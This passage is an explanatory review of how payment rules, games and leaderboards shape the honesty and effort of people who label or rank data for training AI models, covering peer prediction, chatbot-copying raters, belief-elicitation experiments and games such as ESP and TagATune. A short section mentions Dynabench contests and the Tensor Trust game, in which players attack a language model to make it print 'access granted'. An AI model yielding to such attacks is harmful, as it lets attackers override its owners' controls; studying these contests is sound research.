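A rater who dislikes risk, or who only needs a certain score to be rehired, therefore has the same reason to be honest as one who cares about average pay. If honesty raised only their average pay, these raters might prefer a lie that pays less on average but more reliably.

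The proof assumes that the answers have an underlying order, which raters can't guess from the labels. It also assumes that every rater is more likely to perceive any two answers in their true order than in reverse, whatever they perceive about the rest. Raters may differ in accuracy, and they may know much more than they report, such as a detailed score for every answer. But a rater with the opposite taste violates the second assumption, because they see pairs in reverse more often than not. Chen and colleagues show that when this assumption fails, there are situations in which no fixed rule of this general kind, based only on peers' reports, makes truthful reporting the best choice.

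| | Bonus-penalty payment (2024) | Kendall tau scoring (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Each rater submits | One comparison | A ranking, a shortlist or a set of tiers |
| Raters needed on the same pair | One | Two or more |
| Raters can differ in accuracy | No | Yes |
| What truth improves, if peers are honest | Average pay | The chance of reaching a given score |
| If everyone submits the same fixed answer | Nobody earns anything | Everyone earns the maximum |

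The last row shows a serious weakness of the newer rule, since raters could all rank answers in the order shown. Chen and colleagues recommend shuffling the answers separately for each rater and rephrasing them, so that raters have no common labels to coordinate on. Among strategies that don't use such labels, ranking honestly earns the most, and only reversing the whole ranking earns as much.

### Sushi and Lady Gaga

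Researchers have tested both rules on a public dataset in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. To test the bonus-penalty payment, Chen and colleagues drew 100 random sets of three kinds of sushi for each person, picked two peers each time, and calculated what the person's real ranking would have earned. They focused on 249 women of similar age and background who had spent more than five minutes on the task, because this group was likely to fit the theory.

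| People | Average pay for the real ranking | Share with positive pay |
|---|---|---|
| Selected group of 249 women | 0.137 | 76.3% |
| All 5,000 | 0.138 | 78.5% |
| 146 women and girls under 30 | 0.175 | 84.2% |
| 23 women from Hokuriku | 0.105 | 69.6% |

Random answers earned about zero on average, and only about half of the people who gave them scored above zero. The method also worked even though only 69% of the sets of three in the selected group satisfied strong transitivity, which it assumes. But the average score of 0.14 is far below the 0.67 that people would earn if they all shared the same ranking. At an average of 0.14, each point has to be worth about $1.45 to cover a 20-cent cost of answering carefully.

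About a fifth of the 5,000 people would have earned no points or lost points with their real rankings. Unusual tastes don't explain all of these cases, because with 100 random draws each, chance alone would leave roughly one person in six at or below zero even if everyone had the same expected score.

A similar test of the network version used records from the music site Last.fm, covering 1,892 users and their friendships. The question was whether a user listened to a given artist. For Lady Gaga, whom 32% listened to, real answers earned 0.37 points on average and 76% of users came out ahead. For the Beatles, the average was only 0.14. The results were weaker still for less popular artists, because a fan whose friends don't share the interest has nobody to agree with.

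In the 2026 tests of Kendall tau scoring, real sushi rankings again tended to earn more than random ones, though not at every score. Chen and colleagues also damaged people's rankings by swapping neighboring items, and average pay fell as the damage increased. In simulations with many items to rank, pay responded more clearly to the quality of a ranking than under six other scoring methods.

All of these tests replay stored data, so they can't show how people respond to being paid this way. The people who ranked the sushi had nothing to gain under these rules from lying, and the Last.fm data records listening habits rather than answers to a question. The tests also compare real rankings mainly with random, shuffled or reversed ones, and nobody would choose to reverse a ranking that most people share. A more tempting lie is to report the order one expects to be popular. Many people know which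 kinds of sushi sell best, so that lie might well pay more than the truth in the sushi test.

The 2024 model also leaves out the effort of forming a judgment. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan include it in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, where an annotator chooses both how hard to work and whether to report honestly, and the judgments follow the same assumptions that developers use to train reward models. They name three desirable properties for a payment rule. "Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility" concerns equilibria in which annotators judge the answers without looking at them. "ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility" is a form of truthful equilibrium. "Effort Competitiveness" concerns whether working hard pays as well as the alternatives. They propose a rule called Acyclic Peer Agreement, whose name suggests that it also uses the fact that consistent preferences contain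 no cycles. The rule is still a research plan, since they write only that they "hope to prove" it has all three properties.

### When raters share a chatbot

Both the bonus-penalty payment and Kendall tau scoring reward raters for agreeing on a ranking, whatever it is based on. If all raters rank answers by length, their reports never conflict, and under the bonus-penalty payment they earn 0.67 points per comparison. That is more than twice what honest raters earn when they agree 73% of the time. Shuffling the answers doesn't help, because raters can still see which is longer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem with an example from peer review, in which people rank reviews by the authors' institutions instead of by quality.

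Gao and colleagues raised this objection against peer prediction in general, and it applies equally to strangers who use the same chatbot. Their reports match without any coordination, and the scoring rule can't separate these matches from honest agreement.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the developer also ask a chatbot to label the tasks, then apply the correlated agreement mechanism of Shnayder and colleagues separately to each group of tasks that received the same label. A rater still gains by agreeing with a peer on the same task, and loses by agreeing with the peer's answer to a different task in the same group. Two raters who copy that chatbot give the same answer to every task in a group, so the bonus and the penalty cancel. Honest raters still earn something if they agree about where the chatbot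 is wrong.

Suppose each comparison has a correct verdict, which is equally likely to be the left or the right answer. Honest raters find it 85% of the time and a chatbot 80% of the time. The chatbot always gives the same verdict when asked again about the same comparison. The table shows average scores per comparison.

| Pair of raters | No chatbot labels | Labels from the raters' chatbot | Labels from an unrelated chatbot, also 80% accurate |
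|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 0.245 | 0.157 | 0.157 |
| One honest, one copying | 0.210 | 0 | 0.134 |
| Both copying | 0.500 | 0 | 0.435 |

Without labels, raters earn twice as much by copying as by being honest if both of them copy. Labels remove the whole reward for copying if they come from the right chatbot, but little of it if they come from the wrong one.

Zhang and colleagues' general condition is that, among tasks with the same chatbot label, two honest raters' answers must be more closely related than two copied answers, or than an honest answer and a copied one. When this holds, the method rewards honest work more than simple cheating, in which a rater does some tasks properly and copies or guesses the rest. To deter every kind of cheating, the developer's labels would have to account for nearly everything that the copied answers have in common with one another and with the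 truth. Otherwise a rater could gain by reading the task and then blending their own verdict with the chatbot's.

The researchers tested these conditions with five language models, including GPT-4, on social media comments that people had rated for toxicity and on 10,461 comparisons of AI answers. The stronger condition generally failed, because two answers from the same model remained related even after the researchers accounted for the developer's label. The weaker one generally held when the developer used the same model as the cheats. On the comparisons, GPT-4's verdicts were more closely related to people's than two experts' verdicts were to each other, but this reversed once the researchers accounted for a separate set of GPT-4 labels.

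Next, they replaced some of the real raters with simulated cheats that copied GPT-4, answered at random, or nearly always gave the most common answer. They then measured how often a real rater scored higher than a cheat.

| Data | Correlated agreement | With chatbot labels |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 84% | 85% |
| Offensive comments | 92% | 94% |
| Toxic comments | 89% | 91% |
| Comparisons of AI answers | 70% | 85% |

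The labels helped most with comparisons of AI answers, where the success rate was at least 77% in nine out of ten simulated crowds, compared with at least 43% for the ordinary method. Labeling half the tasks was enough to beat the ordinary method in nearly every case. If the developer doesn't know which chatbot the raters use, it can calculate a score for each likely chatbot and keep the lowest.

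Even so, a cheat outscored a real rater about 15% of the time, so a developer shouldn't dismiss anyone on this evidence alone. The experiment also treats all the original raters as honest, though some may have cheated. And the simulated cheats don't adapt to the scoring rule, whereas paid annotators might try to get around it by switching to an obscure model or changing a few of its verdicts.

A developer could use the same approach against other shortcuts it can measure. For example, to remove the reward for ranking by length, it could match each comparison with others in which the longer answer is on the same side. But the developer has to think of the shortcut first, and raters with minority tastes still earn more by hiding them.

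Better chatbots also shrink the reward for honest work. An honest rater whose verdicts always match the chatbot's earns nothing, because the method pays only for information that the chatbot's label doesn't already provide. In the example above, where the chatbot finds the correct verdict 80% of the time, each point must be worth $1.28 to cover 20 cents' worth of careful reading. If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, honest raters earn only 0.047 points per comparison, and each point must be worth $4.30. Zhang and colleagues warn that if models clearly surpass people at a task, the agreement left among human answers after this correction may come from shared mistakes, which the method would then reward.

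## Do people respond to truth-telling payments as theory predicts?

Other researchers have paid people under truth-telling rules and watched what they did, rather than replaying old answers as in the sushi and music tests. When such a rule makes people more honest, they may have understood the payment and seen that the truth earns more, or they may have trusted a statement that honesty pays without working it out. They may also have taken more care because they were told about scores and bonuses. The reason matters to developers because annotators who merely trust the statement may stop being honest once they study their pay.

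### Admissions, coins and dice

One early experiment used Prelec's truth serum, which rewards answers that are more common than people predict. Researchers emailed 5,964 academic psychologists in the United States an anonymous survey asking whether they had engaged in ten questionable research practices, and 2,155 responded. The researchers promised one group a donation to a charity of each respondent's choice, with the amount based on how truthful the answers were under the scoring formula. In the comparison group, the donation didn't depend on the answers.

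| Practice | Admitted it, ordinary donation | Admitted it, truth-based donation |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving some of a study's conditions out of a paper | 27.7% | 27.4% |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Admissions rose most for the practices that respondents found hardest to defend, as one would expect if the incentive overcame embarrassment. But only two of the ten differences, those for stopping data collection early and for claiming to have predicted an unexpected finding, were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The true rates are also unknown, so interpreting more admissions as greater honesty assumes that people rarely confess to things they haven't done.

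The psychologists received a link to Prelec's article but no details of the scoring. Some may have read the article and understood the incentive, but it seems more likely that most trusted what the researchers told them about it.

Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017), in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, asked workers on Mechanical Turk to toss a coin five times in private and paid them a cent for every head they reported. The 2,032 people in the comparison group reported 43% tails. Another 1,822 people, who were told that an algorithm would score their truthfulness and that the top third would earn 50 cents more, reported 47% tails. Honest reports would average about 50% tails, so the comparison group misreported about one tail in seven as a head, and the second group about one in seventeen.

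The scoring formula itself can hardly explain this improvement. Suppose everyone reports honestly and predicts that half of all tosses will be heads. Neither answer is then more common than predicted, so both score zero, and the extra cent for a head makes lying the better choice. Prelec's method needs questions where a person's own answer is evidence about other people's answers, which the result of a fair coin toss is not. Participants who reported more heads did predict more heads from others, but this may be because people who cheat expect others to cheat.

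The announcement is a more likely cause. Participants read that researchers at MIT had developed "an algorithm for detecting truth telling", and they never saw their scores. Frank and colleagues concede that the threat of such an algorithm may have been enough to make people more honest. They did rule out higher expected earnings as the cause, because raising the comparison group's pay to match didn't improve its honesty.

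A second experiment, with dice, tried to separate the effect of the threat from that of the payment. Participants earned a cent for every spot they reported over five rolls. One group of 1,050 had no truth incentive, a second group of 1,010 knew only that an algorithm would score them, and a third group of 947 saw the current score beside each option as they answered. Both scored groups reported more plausible rolls than the first group, although some people in every group still claimed five sixes. The group that saw the scores came closest to an honest distribution of single rolls, but the difference between it and the group with hidden scores was small enough to be due to chance. Most of the measurable effect therefore appeared even when participants couldn't see how their answers would score.

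Reporting a coin toss takes no skill, so this evidence doesn't show whether truth-telling payments make people work harder. In *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) compared a range of social and financial incentives for online workers doing a content analysis, a task closer to annotation because it required judgment. Workers did better than chance overall, but their accuracy depended heavily on question difficulty. The most successful schemes combined money with a request to think about how other workers would answer, and one of them drew on a description of Prelec's truth serum. Predicting other people's answers may make workers look at the material more closely whatever the payment rule, so this result fits the third explanation, greater care, at least as well as the first.

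### Halloween candy

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) recruited 1,988 Mechanical Turk workers for a Halloween game and showed them exactly what each report would earn. Each player secretly receives a candy from a house that gives out M&M's either 20% or 70% of the time, and gummy bears otherwise. A clown then asks everyone which candy they got and pays them according to what the whole group claims.

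Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds under one of four peer-prediction rules, and each player's bonus was their average reward per round. Honest reporting was an equilibrium under all four rules.

| Rule | Reward if all are honest | Reward if all make the same claim | Games that settled on fixed claims | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pays, and pays most for M&M's | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46%, all "M&M's" | About 5% |
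| Matching pays the same for both candies | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36%, all "gummy bears" | Under 4% |
| Unanimous groups are unstable | $0.90 | $0.80 | Under 5%, three against one | None |
| Unanimous groups earn little | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2%, all "M&M's" | None |

Under the first two rules, many players found a way to earn more than honesty paid, even though they couldn't talk to one another. When the two candies paid the same, players who stopped reporting honestly nearly always switched to reporting gummy bears, which made up 55% of all candies. Some wrote afterwards that they had done this deliberately. Game theory had correctly identified these outcomes as equilibria, but Miller and colleagues were wrong to expect that the honest equilibrium would be the natural one for people to choose.

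Under the last two rules, making blind agreement unprofitable stopped players from agreeing blindly but didn't make them honest. Under the third rule, more than half used a strategy close to random guessing, perhaps because they couldn't work out what the payment table rewarded. Later cross-task rules also make blind agreement unprofitable, but by a different method that this experiment didn't test.

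Another 411 people played alone for a flat 90 cents. Two-thirds of them told the truth in every round, compared with between 15% and 20% of players under three of the four peer rules. Gao and colleagues suggest that the truth was the easiest thing to report when people had nothing to gain by lying.

Kong and colleagues object that the game was unfavorable to peer prediction in two ways. Looking at a candy takes no effort, so players on flat pay had no work to skip. Players also saw the payments but were never told that honesty was an equilibrium, which a real developer would have good reason to tell them. The tutorial presented lying as acceptable, since the researchers wanted to study strategy without the usual fear of rejection. Players faced the same group every round and saw a summary of its earlier claims, whereas an annotator whose peers change at random would find it harder to coordinate.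 The flat-pay group differed from the others in who they played with as well as how they were paid. The experiment therefore shows that people can find and exploit an uninformative equilibrium, but it is weak evidence that they would do so in ordinary annotation work.

### When the numbers make people less honest

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, told participants that honesty pays and varied what else they knew. They argue that truth should both maximize a reporter's expected payment and be what people actually choose. They call a rule that meets both conditions behaviorally incentive compatible, and propose two minimum tests. Information about the incentives should make people more truthful, and most people who see only the incentives, without being asked about their beliefs, should choose the option that is best in theory.

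They applied these tests to the binarized scoring rule, a popular method for eliciting beliefs. The rule turns quadratic scores into chances of winning a fixed prize, here $8, so in theory even people who dislike risk do best by being honest. Participants learned the probability that a red urn rather than a blue one had been selected, then had to report it. If it was 80%, the rule offered them these chances.

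| Reported chance of red | Chance of winning if red | Chance of winning if blue | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% (honest) | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The experiment had 299 students in five groups of about 60, and each student made ten such reports. All of them read that their most accurate guess would give them the best chance of winning. The next table covers four of the groups.

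| Further information | False reports | False reports when the true chance wasn't 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 20.3% |
| A verbal description of how the prize is decided | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| The chances of winning for each report, with a calculator | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| The chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 52.8% |

Students who knew the numbers were about twice as likely to give a false report as those who had only the statement, so the rule failed the first test. Students in the fifth group started with only the statement and saw their chances of winning after each round. Their rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

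False reports by students who saw the numbers tended to move towards 50%. This was tempting because a student who reported 70% instead of 80% lowered the overall chance of winning by only one percentage point, worth 8 cents, and had a much better chance if the urn turned out to be blue. Several students wrote that they had stayed at 50% because it guaranteed a 75% chance of the prize. The calculator, which combined the two chances into one, helped some of them. From the differences between groups, Danz and colleagues estimate that trouble combining the chances caused about a quarter of the false reports in the full-information group when the true chance wasn't 50%. They estimate that about 37% came from other features of the incentives, such as the opportunity to hedge, and that the remaining 38% would have occurred without any numbers.

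In the second test, 162 people chose directly among 11 pairs of lottery tickets that gave the same chances of winning as the scoring rule. When the red ticket had a 20% chance of counting, most people did not choose the pair that maximized their chance of winning, and half of all participants chose a pair closer to even odds.

This design isolates the effect of the numbers, because the payment and the statement were the same for all five groups. Carelessness probably doesn't explain the differences, since participants only had to repeat a figure on the screen. But every group received the statement, so the experiment can't show how many people were honest because they trusted it. The Halloween players on flat pay were mostly honest without any such statement, which suggests that many people report what they see when they have no reason to do otherwise.

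To separate all three explanations, an experiment would have to vary the payment rule, the statement and the numbers independently. It would also have to use questions that have known answers but take effort, and record how long people spend on them. If the statement improved answers as much under a flat fee as under a scoring rule, trust would be the likely cause. If accuracy rose with time spent, even on questions where nobody had a reason to lie, the likely cause would be care.

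Danz and colleagues found the same pattern with the ordinary quadratic rule as with the binarized rule. When the true chance wasn't 50%, showing participants the payoff numbers raised false reports from 25.6% to 39.2%. In a review of experiments, *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) conclude that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs fail such tests.

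### What to tell annotators

A developer could simply tell annotators that honesty pays and leave out the numbers. The rule needn't be completely secret, since a short description of the procedure seems to do little harm. Few people may want the details. Of the 60 students who received only that statement, one accepted an offer to see the payment rule afterwards.

Annotators, however, work for weeks or months and see what they earn. In the fifth group, false reports reached the level of the fully informed group within four rounds. Annotators can also compare notes, and one may post the payment formula on a forum. A rule that works only while people don't understand it is therefore a poor choice for a long project. Danz and colleagues also find it jarring to rely on incentives that participants can't see.

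The statement also has to be true for the person who reads it. Under most peer scoring, it is false for annotators whose tastes are opposite to their peers'. An annotator who discovers this has reason to doubt everything else the developer says about pay.

A better response is to ask simpler questions with larger differences in reward. Danz and colleagues suggest asking which outcome is most likely and paying only if the answer is right. Someone who thinks red has an 80% chance then has an 80% chance of winning $8 by saying "red" and a 20% chance by saying "blue". Saying "blue" would cost them $4.80 on average, compared with 8 cents for reporting 70% instead of 80%, and the question gives them no way to hedge.

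Ordinary comparisons of AI answers already have this simple form, if the developer has a trusted verdict on which to base payment. The danger is greater when a developer asks annotators how sure they are, or asks them to predict other people's answers, as Prelec's method does. Students with full information shifted their reports toward the middle, and did so more when the probabilities were more extreme. The researchers estimate that people with beliefs of 80% and 70% would report about 71% and 67% on average. A developer would then see two comparisons as almost equally clear when annotators thought one was noticeably clearer.

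Peer-prediction payments are harder still to explain. Miller and colleagues' payment table sometimes pays more for disagreement than for agreement, so annotators who study it may well decide that it rewards something other than the truth. People can more easily understand a rule such as "we check some of your answers, and you earn a bonus if they are right", and they can test it against their own pay. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown report that a grading system of this kind, which compared some of the marks students gave with those of trusted graders, worked well over three years in a large class.

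These five experiments used coins, candies, urns, confessions and content analysis, so their percentages may not carry over to comparisons of AI answers. A developer can check by running the first test of Danz and colleagues on its own annotators. The developer would show a random half the full payment rule, give the others only a general statement, and compare the two groups' accuracy on questions with known answers. If the half shown the full rule is less accurate, the rule needs changing even if it should work in theory.

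## Do games reward honest answers?

In a game with a purpose, people produce useful data as they play, such as labels for pictures or music. They play for fun and points instead of money. Players often don't know how their answers will be used, so they have little reason to try to steer a model. But they want to win, so the scoring rule has to make honest answers a good way to win.

### Two strangers and a picture

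Von Ahn and Dabbish's *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* describes the best-known example, the ESP game, which went online in August 2003. The server pairs two strangers and shows them the same picture. Neither can see what the other types. Once both have typed the same word, it becomes a label for the picture, the players earn points, and the next picture appears. They have two and a half minutes for 15 pictures and earn a large bonus for finishing them all.

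This is output agreement with points as the reward, and the only instruction to players is to "think like each other". Because the picture is all that two strangers have in common, the easiest way to match is to type something about it. A pair who had agreed in advance to type "a" every time would match faster, and most of the other rules exist to prevent this. Random pairing keeps friends apart, and the server starts games only every 30 seconds, so logging in at the same moment doesn't help. Partners must have different internet addresses, which makes it hard for one person to play both sides.

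A popular website could still persuade thousands of players to type "a". The average time to a match would then drop sharply, and the server could respond by pairing people with recordings of earlier, honest games, where "a" wouldn't match. The developer can also require several pairs to agree on a word before accepting it, though the first version accepted a word from a single pair. Once a word becomes a label, it is taboo for later pairs who see the same picture.

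In four months, 13,630 people produced 1,271,451 labels for 293,760 pictures. Von Ahn and Dabbish asked 15 other people to judge the first six labels for each of 20 pictures. On average, the judges said they would use 85% of the words to describe the picture to someone who couldn't see it, and that 1.7% had nothing to do with it. That is a good result for players who weren't told to describe anything. But the judges considered only whether the labels fitted, and a label that fits may add little information.

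### Why players type "car"

Jain and Parkes (2013), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game*, treat each round as two decisions. A player first chooses between low effort, which means thinking only of the most common words that fit the picture, and high effort, which means drawing on all the words that fit. Either way, the player thinks of a fixed number of words at random, with common words more likely than rare ones. The player then decides in what order to type them.

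*The Role of Game Theory in Human Computation Systems* (Jain and Parkes, 2009) gives an example in which the picture shows a red Ferrari and four words fit: "car", "red", "road" and "Ferrari". Each player thinks of two words. At high effort, the first word to come to mind is "car" with probability 48%, "red" with 24%, "road" with 16% and "Ferrari" with 12%. These probabilities roughly follow the pattern of word frequencies in English, where the second most common word is half as common as the first, the third is a third as common, and so on. At low effort, "Ferrari" never comes to mind.

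Suppose a player wants to match quickly and has thought of "car" and "road". A low-effort partner who types common words first will start with "car" 87% of the time and with "red" otherwise, so "road" can't match at the first attempt and the player should start with "car". Jain and Parkes prove that typing common words first is the best reply to a partner who does the same, whatever the exact frequencies. Players will sometimes regret it, for example when they have "car" and "red" and the partner has "red" and "road", but they can't know this in advance.

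The next table shows how the choice of effort affects the chance of a match when both players type common words first.

| Player's effort | Partner's effort | Match on the first word | Match within two words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 78% | 100% |
| High | Low | 71% | 93% |
| Low | High | 71% | 93% |
| High | High | 65% | 90% |

Jain and Parkes prove that low effort does better against either kind of partner unless all words are equally frequent, even though the model includes no penalty for thinking harder. Players in this equilibrium aren't lying, since "car" is a correct label, but they have no reason to tell the developer anything that isn't obvious.

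Records of real games fit this prediction. In *Rethinking the ESP Game*, Weber, Robertson and Vojnovic (2009) wrote a program that played without looking at the pictures and guessed the next label from the taboo words, which players may not enter. It matched its human partner on 69% of all pictures, and on 81% of those with at least one taboo word. If a program can predict a label without the picture, a person who has seen the picture adds little information by typing it. In the same data, 81% of the pictures labeled "guy" also had the label "man".

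Taboo words, which were meant to push players towards more specific labels, also give them a hint. Bodoff and Vaknin (2013), in *Don't Look Here*, had 20 volunteers play with the taboo words on screen and another 20 play with each word hidden until someone tried to use it. Players who could see the list suggested words closer in meaning to those on it. Their final labels for each picture were also more alike, with an average similarity of 0.24 compared with 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Seeing "dog" may simply have brought "animal" to mind, or players may have reasoned that a partner who saw "dog" would try "animal" next. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but hiding the list would help in either case.

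### Paying more for "Ferrari"

Jain and Parkes then consider players who prefer to match on rarer words, because those earn more points, and who have enough time for speed not to matter. Typing common words first is now never better than the alternatives and sometimes worse, and if one player starts with the rarest word, the other does best to start with it too. Typing rare words first helps even if nobody tries harder. Two low-effort players will label the picture "car" in 76% of rounds if they type common words first, but in only 36% if they type rare words first.

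Whether players try harder depends on the size of the rewards. The table gives each player's average points per round under two scoring rules when both players type rare words first.

| Points for "car", "red", "road", "Ferrari" | Both make high effort | One high, one low | Both make low effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.72 | 1.63 | 1.86 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8 | 2.20 | 1.81 | 2.08 |

Under either rule, a player whose partner puts in high effort loses points by switching to low effort, so high effort is an equilibrium. Jain and Parkes prove that equal steps between words, or points that at least double, are enough to make high effort an equilibrium when word frequencies follow the English pattern. But low effort is also an equilibrium under both rules. With equal steps, it earns more points than high effort in this example, because low-effort players always match.

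The incentive is also weak. With equal steps, high effort gains a player only 0.09 points per round, before subtracting anything for the effort itself. A player who finds searching for "Ferrari" tiresome may well not bother. Even when both players put in high effort, they agree on "Ferrari" in only 8% of rounds.

A developer would also have to know which words are rare for a picture before collecting labels for it. Jain and Parkes suggest awarding some points at once and adding more later, as further games reveal which words people use. Google's version of the game awarded 50 to 150 points depending on how specific a label was, according to *Fight or Unite* by Goh, Ang and colleagues. Weber and colleagues found that its labels still included many colors, synonyms and generic words. Larger bonuses might have changed this, but they would also have made cheating more rewarding, since players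 who agree to type "xylophone" on every picture score highest when rare words earn the most points.

### Clues, comparisons and a blocker

Other games are won in different ways, so they reward different kinds of answers. In Verbosity, which Liu and Miao (2016) describe in *A Survey of Incentives and Mechanism Design for Human Computation Systems*, one player sees a secret word and gives clues, such as "it has a keyboard" for "laptop", until the other guesses it. Both players score when the guess is right, so the clue-giver has good reason to be informative. Von Ahn, Liu and Blum use a similar idea in *Peekaboom*, where one player helps the other guess a word by uncovering parts of a picture, which shows where the object is.

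However, a clue only has to match what the guesser believes. "It hates the color red" is a good clue for "bull", although bulls can't see red as people do. A game that collects common knowledge this way will also collect common mistakes, and a player who knows better has no reason to correct them.

In the game TagATune, two players each hear a clip, describe it, and read the other's description. Both then say whether the clips are the same, and they score only if both are right. Law and von Ahn's first version, described in *Input-Agreement*, was a matching game for sounds, and players gave up on 36% of the clips. One would type "cars on a street" and the other "traffic", and the only strategy that worked was to use very general words. In the new version, players passed on only 0.5% of 439,760 rounds. Some of this improvement may be due to the clips, because the first version used only sound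 effects and the second used mostly music.

The natural way to win at TagATune is to describe the clips accurately, and specific descriptions help more than general ones. "Music" fits both clips whether or not they are the same, while "sitar" helps players tell them apart. Typing "a" every time gives no information about the clip. Players could still invent a code, such as "x" for any clip with a singer, that would help them win but be useless to the developer. Players also typed "same" more than 12,000 times and "diff" more than 11,000 times to signal their decisions, but a developer can easily filter these out.

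Law and von Ahn argue that such a game has to be cooperative, because opponents would give each other misleading descriptions. Competition works better when it comes from a third person. In *KissKissBan*, by Ho, Chang and colleagues (2009), a blocker spends seven seconds listing words for a picture, and two partners then try to match on a word that isn't on the list. They can't see the list, and they lose points and time if they enter a blocked word. For a picture of a Ferrari, a sensible blocker lists "car" and "red", so the partners must both think of a word the blocker missed. The blocker also has a reason to watch for partners who agreed on a word in advance, since blocking that word earns points. Ho and colleagues report a more diverse set of labels, but the partners would do just as well with an unusual word that was wrong, if both thought of it.

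### What fun does to accuracy

Goh and colleagues compared games with plain labeling. They gave 103 students five minutes with one of three programs: a form for typing labels, a matching game like ESP, or a race in which the first player to type a word from a hidden list won the points. They counted how many of each student's labels appeared on a list that three researchers had written.

| Program | Correct labels | Generic labels among them |
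|---|---|---|
| Plain form | 19.2 | 8.7 |
| Matching game | 12.3 | 3.4 |
| Race | 13.7 | 6.8 |

Students liked the games more than the plain form but produced fewer correct labels with them. Most of the plain form's lead over the matching game came from generic words, such as colors. The three programs did about equally well on the most specific labels. The number of correct labels also depends on speed, so a lower count doesn't show that players were wrong more often.

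The students who used the form had agreed to take part in a study, and a researcher had just asked them to be specific. They also worked for only five minutes, which is too short for boredom to matter much. Games help most over longer periods, when unpaid people would otherwise stop. More than 80% of the ESP game's early players came back on another day, and 33 of them played over 1,000 games each. A developer may get more good labels in total from a game, even if it produces fewer good labels per minute.

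### Leaderboards and contests for language models

Computers can now label most pictures without help, but some projects have started using points and rankings to collect training data for language models. OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project that began in late 2022, recruited more than 13,000 volunteers to write prompts, write the replies a good assistant would give, and rank one another's replies. Its website showed a leaderboard of contributors.

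The effect of a leaderboard depends on what earns the points. If volunteers get five points for every set of replies they rank, someone who spends two minutes on each set earns 150 points an hour, while someone who ranks each set at random in ten seconds earns 1,800. Like a flat fee, this rule rewards only speed. If the points depend on agreement with other volunteers, people earn the most by giving the popular ranking. Volunteers who care about the project may rank carefully under either rule, but the leaderboard doesn't reward their care and places them below people who don't.

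A game can give people points for their replies based on how others rank them. Question-and-answer sites already do this. On Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, votes from other users raise a contributor's reputation, which brings extra privileges. This rewards replies that voters like. Those replies will often be correct when voters can run the code, but on questions voters can't check, a confident and fluent reply may do as well as a correct one.

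Rewarding only the best reply can also affect when people contribute. Jain and Parkes (2009) describe a model of Yahoo! Answers in which later answers build on earlier ones. If pieces of information are worth more in combination, everyone waits until the last moment, because an early answer gives rivals something to improve on.

Contests to make a model fail reward unusual inputs. On Dynabench, a platform that Facebook's AI researchers launched in 2020, people write questions they expect a model to get wrong. A contributor succeeds when the model's answer differs from the one the contributor gives as correct. The easiest way to cheat is to call a right answer wrong, so other people have to check each supposed failure. In Tensor Trust, an online game from 2023, players break into one another's accounts by getting a language model to print "access granted". The server can detect those words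 by itself, so the game doesn't depend on players to report honestly whether an attack worked.

This makes contests a reliable source of examples of failure, provided that each one can be confirmed. Contests are a poor measure of how often a model fails in ordinary use, because players search for exceptions and repeat any trick that keeps earning points.

### Facts and tastes

Matchin, another game that Law and von Ahn describe, resembles the comparisons used to train language models. Two players see the same pair of pictures, and each votes for the one they think the other will prefer. They score if their votes match. Suppose 70% of people prefer picture A. If others vote for their own favorites, a player will match 70% of the time by voting for A and only 30% of the time by voting for B. A player who knows this has reason to vote for A even if they prefer B, and once everyone reasons this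 way, A gets all the votes.

The game asks for a prediction, so these votes aren't lies. They may be enough for a developer who only wants to know which picture is more popular, but they don't show that 30% prefer B.

Games work better for factual labels than for preferences because players who look more carefully are more likely to agree. A player who recognizes the Ferrari can expect an attentive partner to recognize it too, so a correct answer can win even if it is unusual. But if a player prefers B, even an attentive partner has only a 30% chance of sharing that preference. The developer can also mix in golden questions, whose answers are already known, but these work only for facts, not for tastes.

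A game could instead ask one player to state a preference and the other to guess it. If both scored for a correct guess, the first player would do best to give the predictable answer. If only the guesser scored, the first player would have no reason to hide an unusual taste, but also no reason to compare the two options carefully.

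## What happens when people want to steer the model?

People who want to steer a model can often do so by exaggerating. Suppose a developer asks five people how cautious a chatbot should be about medical questions, on a scale from 0 to 10, and uses the average answer. They want 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. If everyone is honest, the caution level will be 5. But if the person who wants 8 reports 10, the average rises to 5.4, which is closer to what that person wants. If the person who wants 2 then reports 0, the average returns to 5, but the developer now thinks opinion is more divided than it is.

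Using the median, the middle of the five answers, removes this temptation. The median is 5 whether the person who wants 8 reports 8 or 10. They could only move it by reporting less than 5, which would take it further from 8. For example, a report of 3 would lower the median to 4. The median is therefore strategyproof, as long as everyone likes the chatbot less the further it is from their ideal level. But it ignores how far people are from the middle. If the two most cautious people wanted 9 and 10, the average would be 6 and the median would still be 5.

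Language models are harder to protect because their answers differ in many ways at once and annotators usually choose between answers instead of giving a number.

### Burying a rival

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model trained on feedback from people who disagree ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. The proof assumes that annotators compare every pair of answers equally often, that data is unlimited, and that the reward model can give each answer any score.

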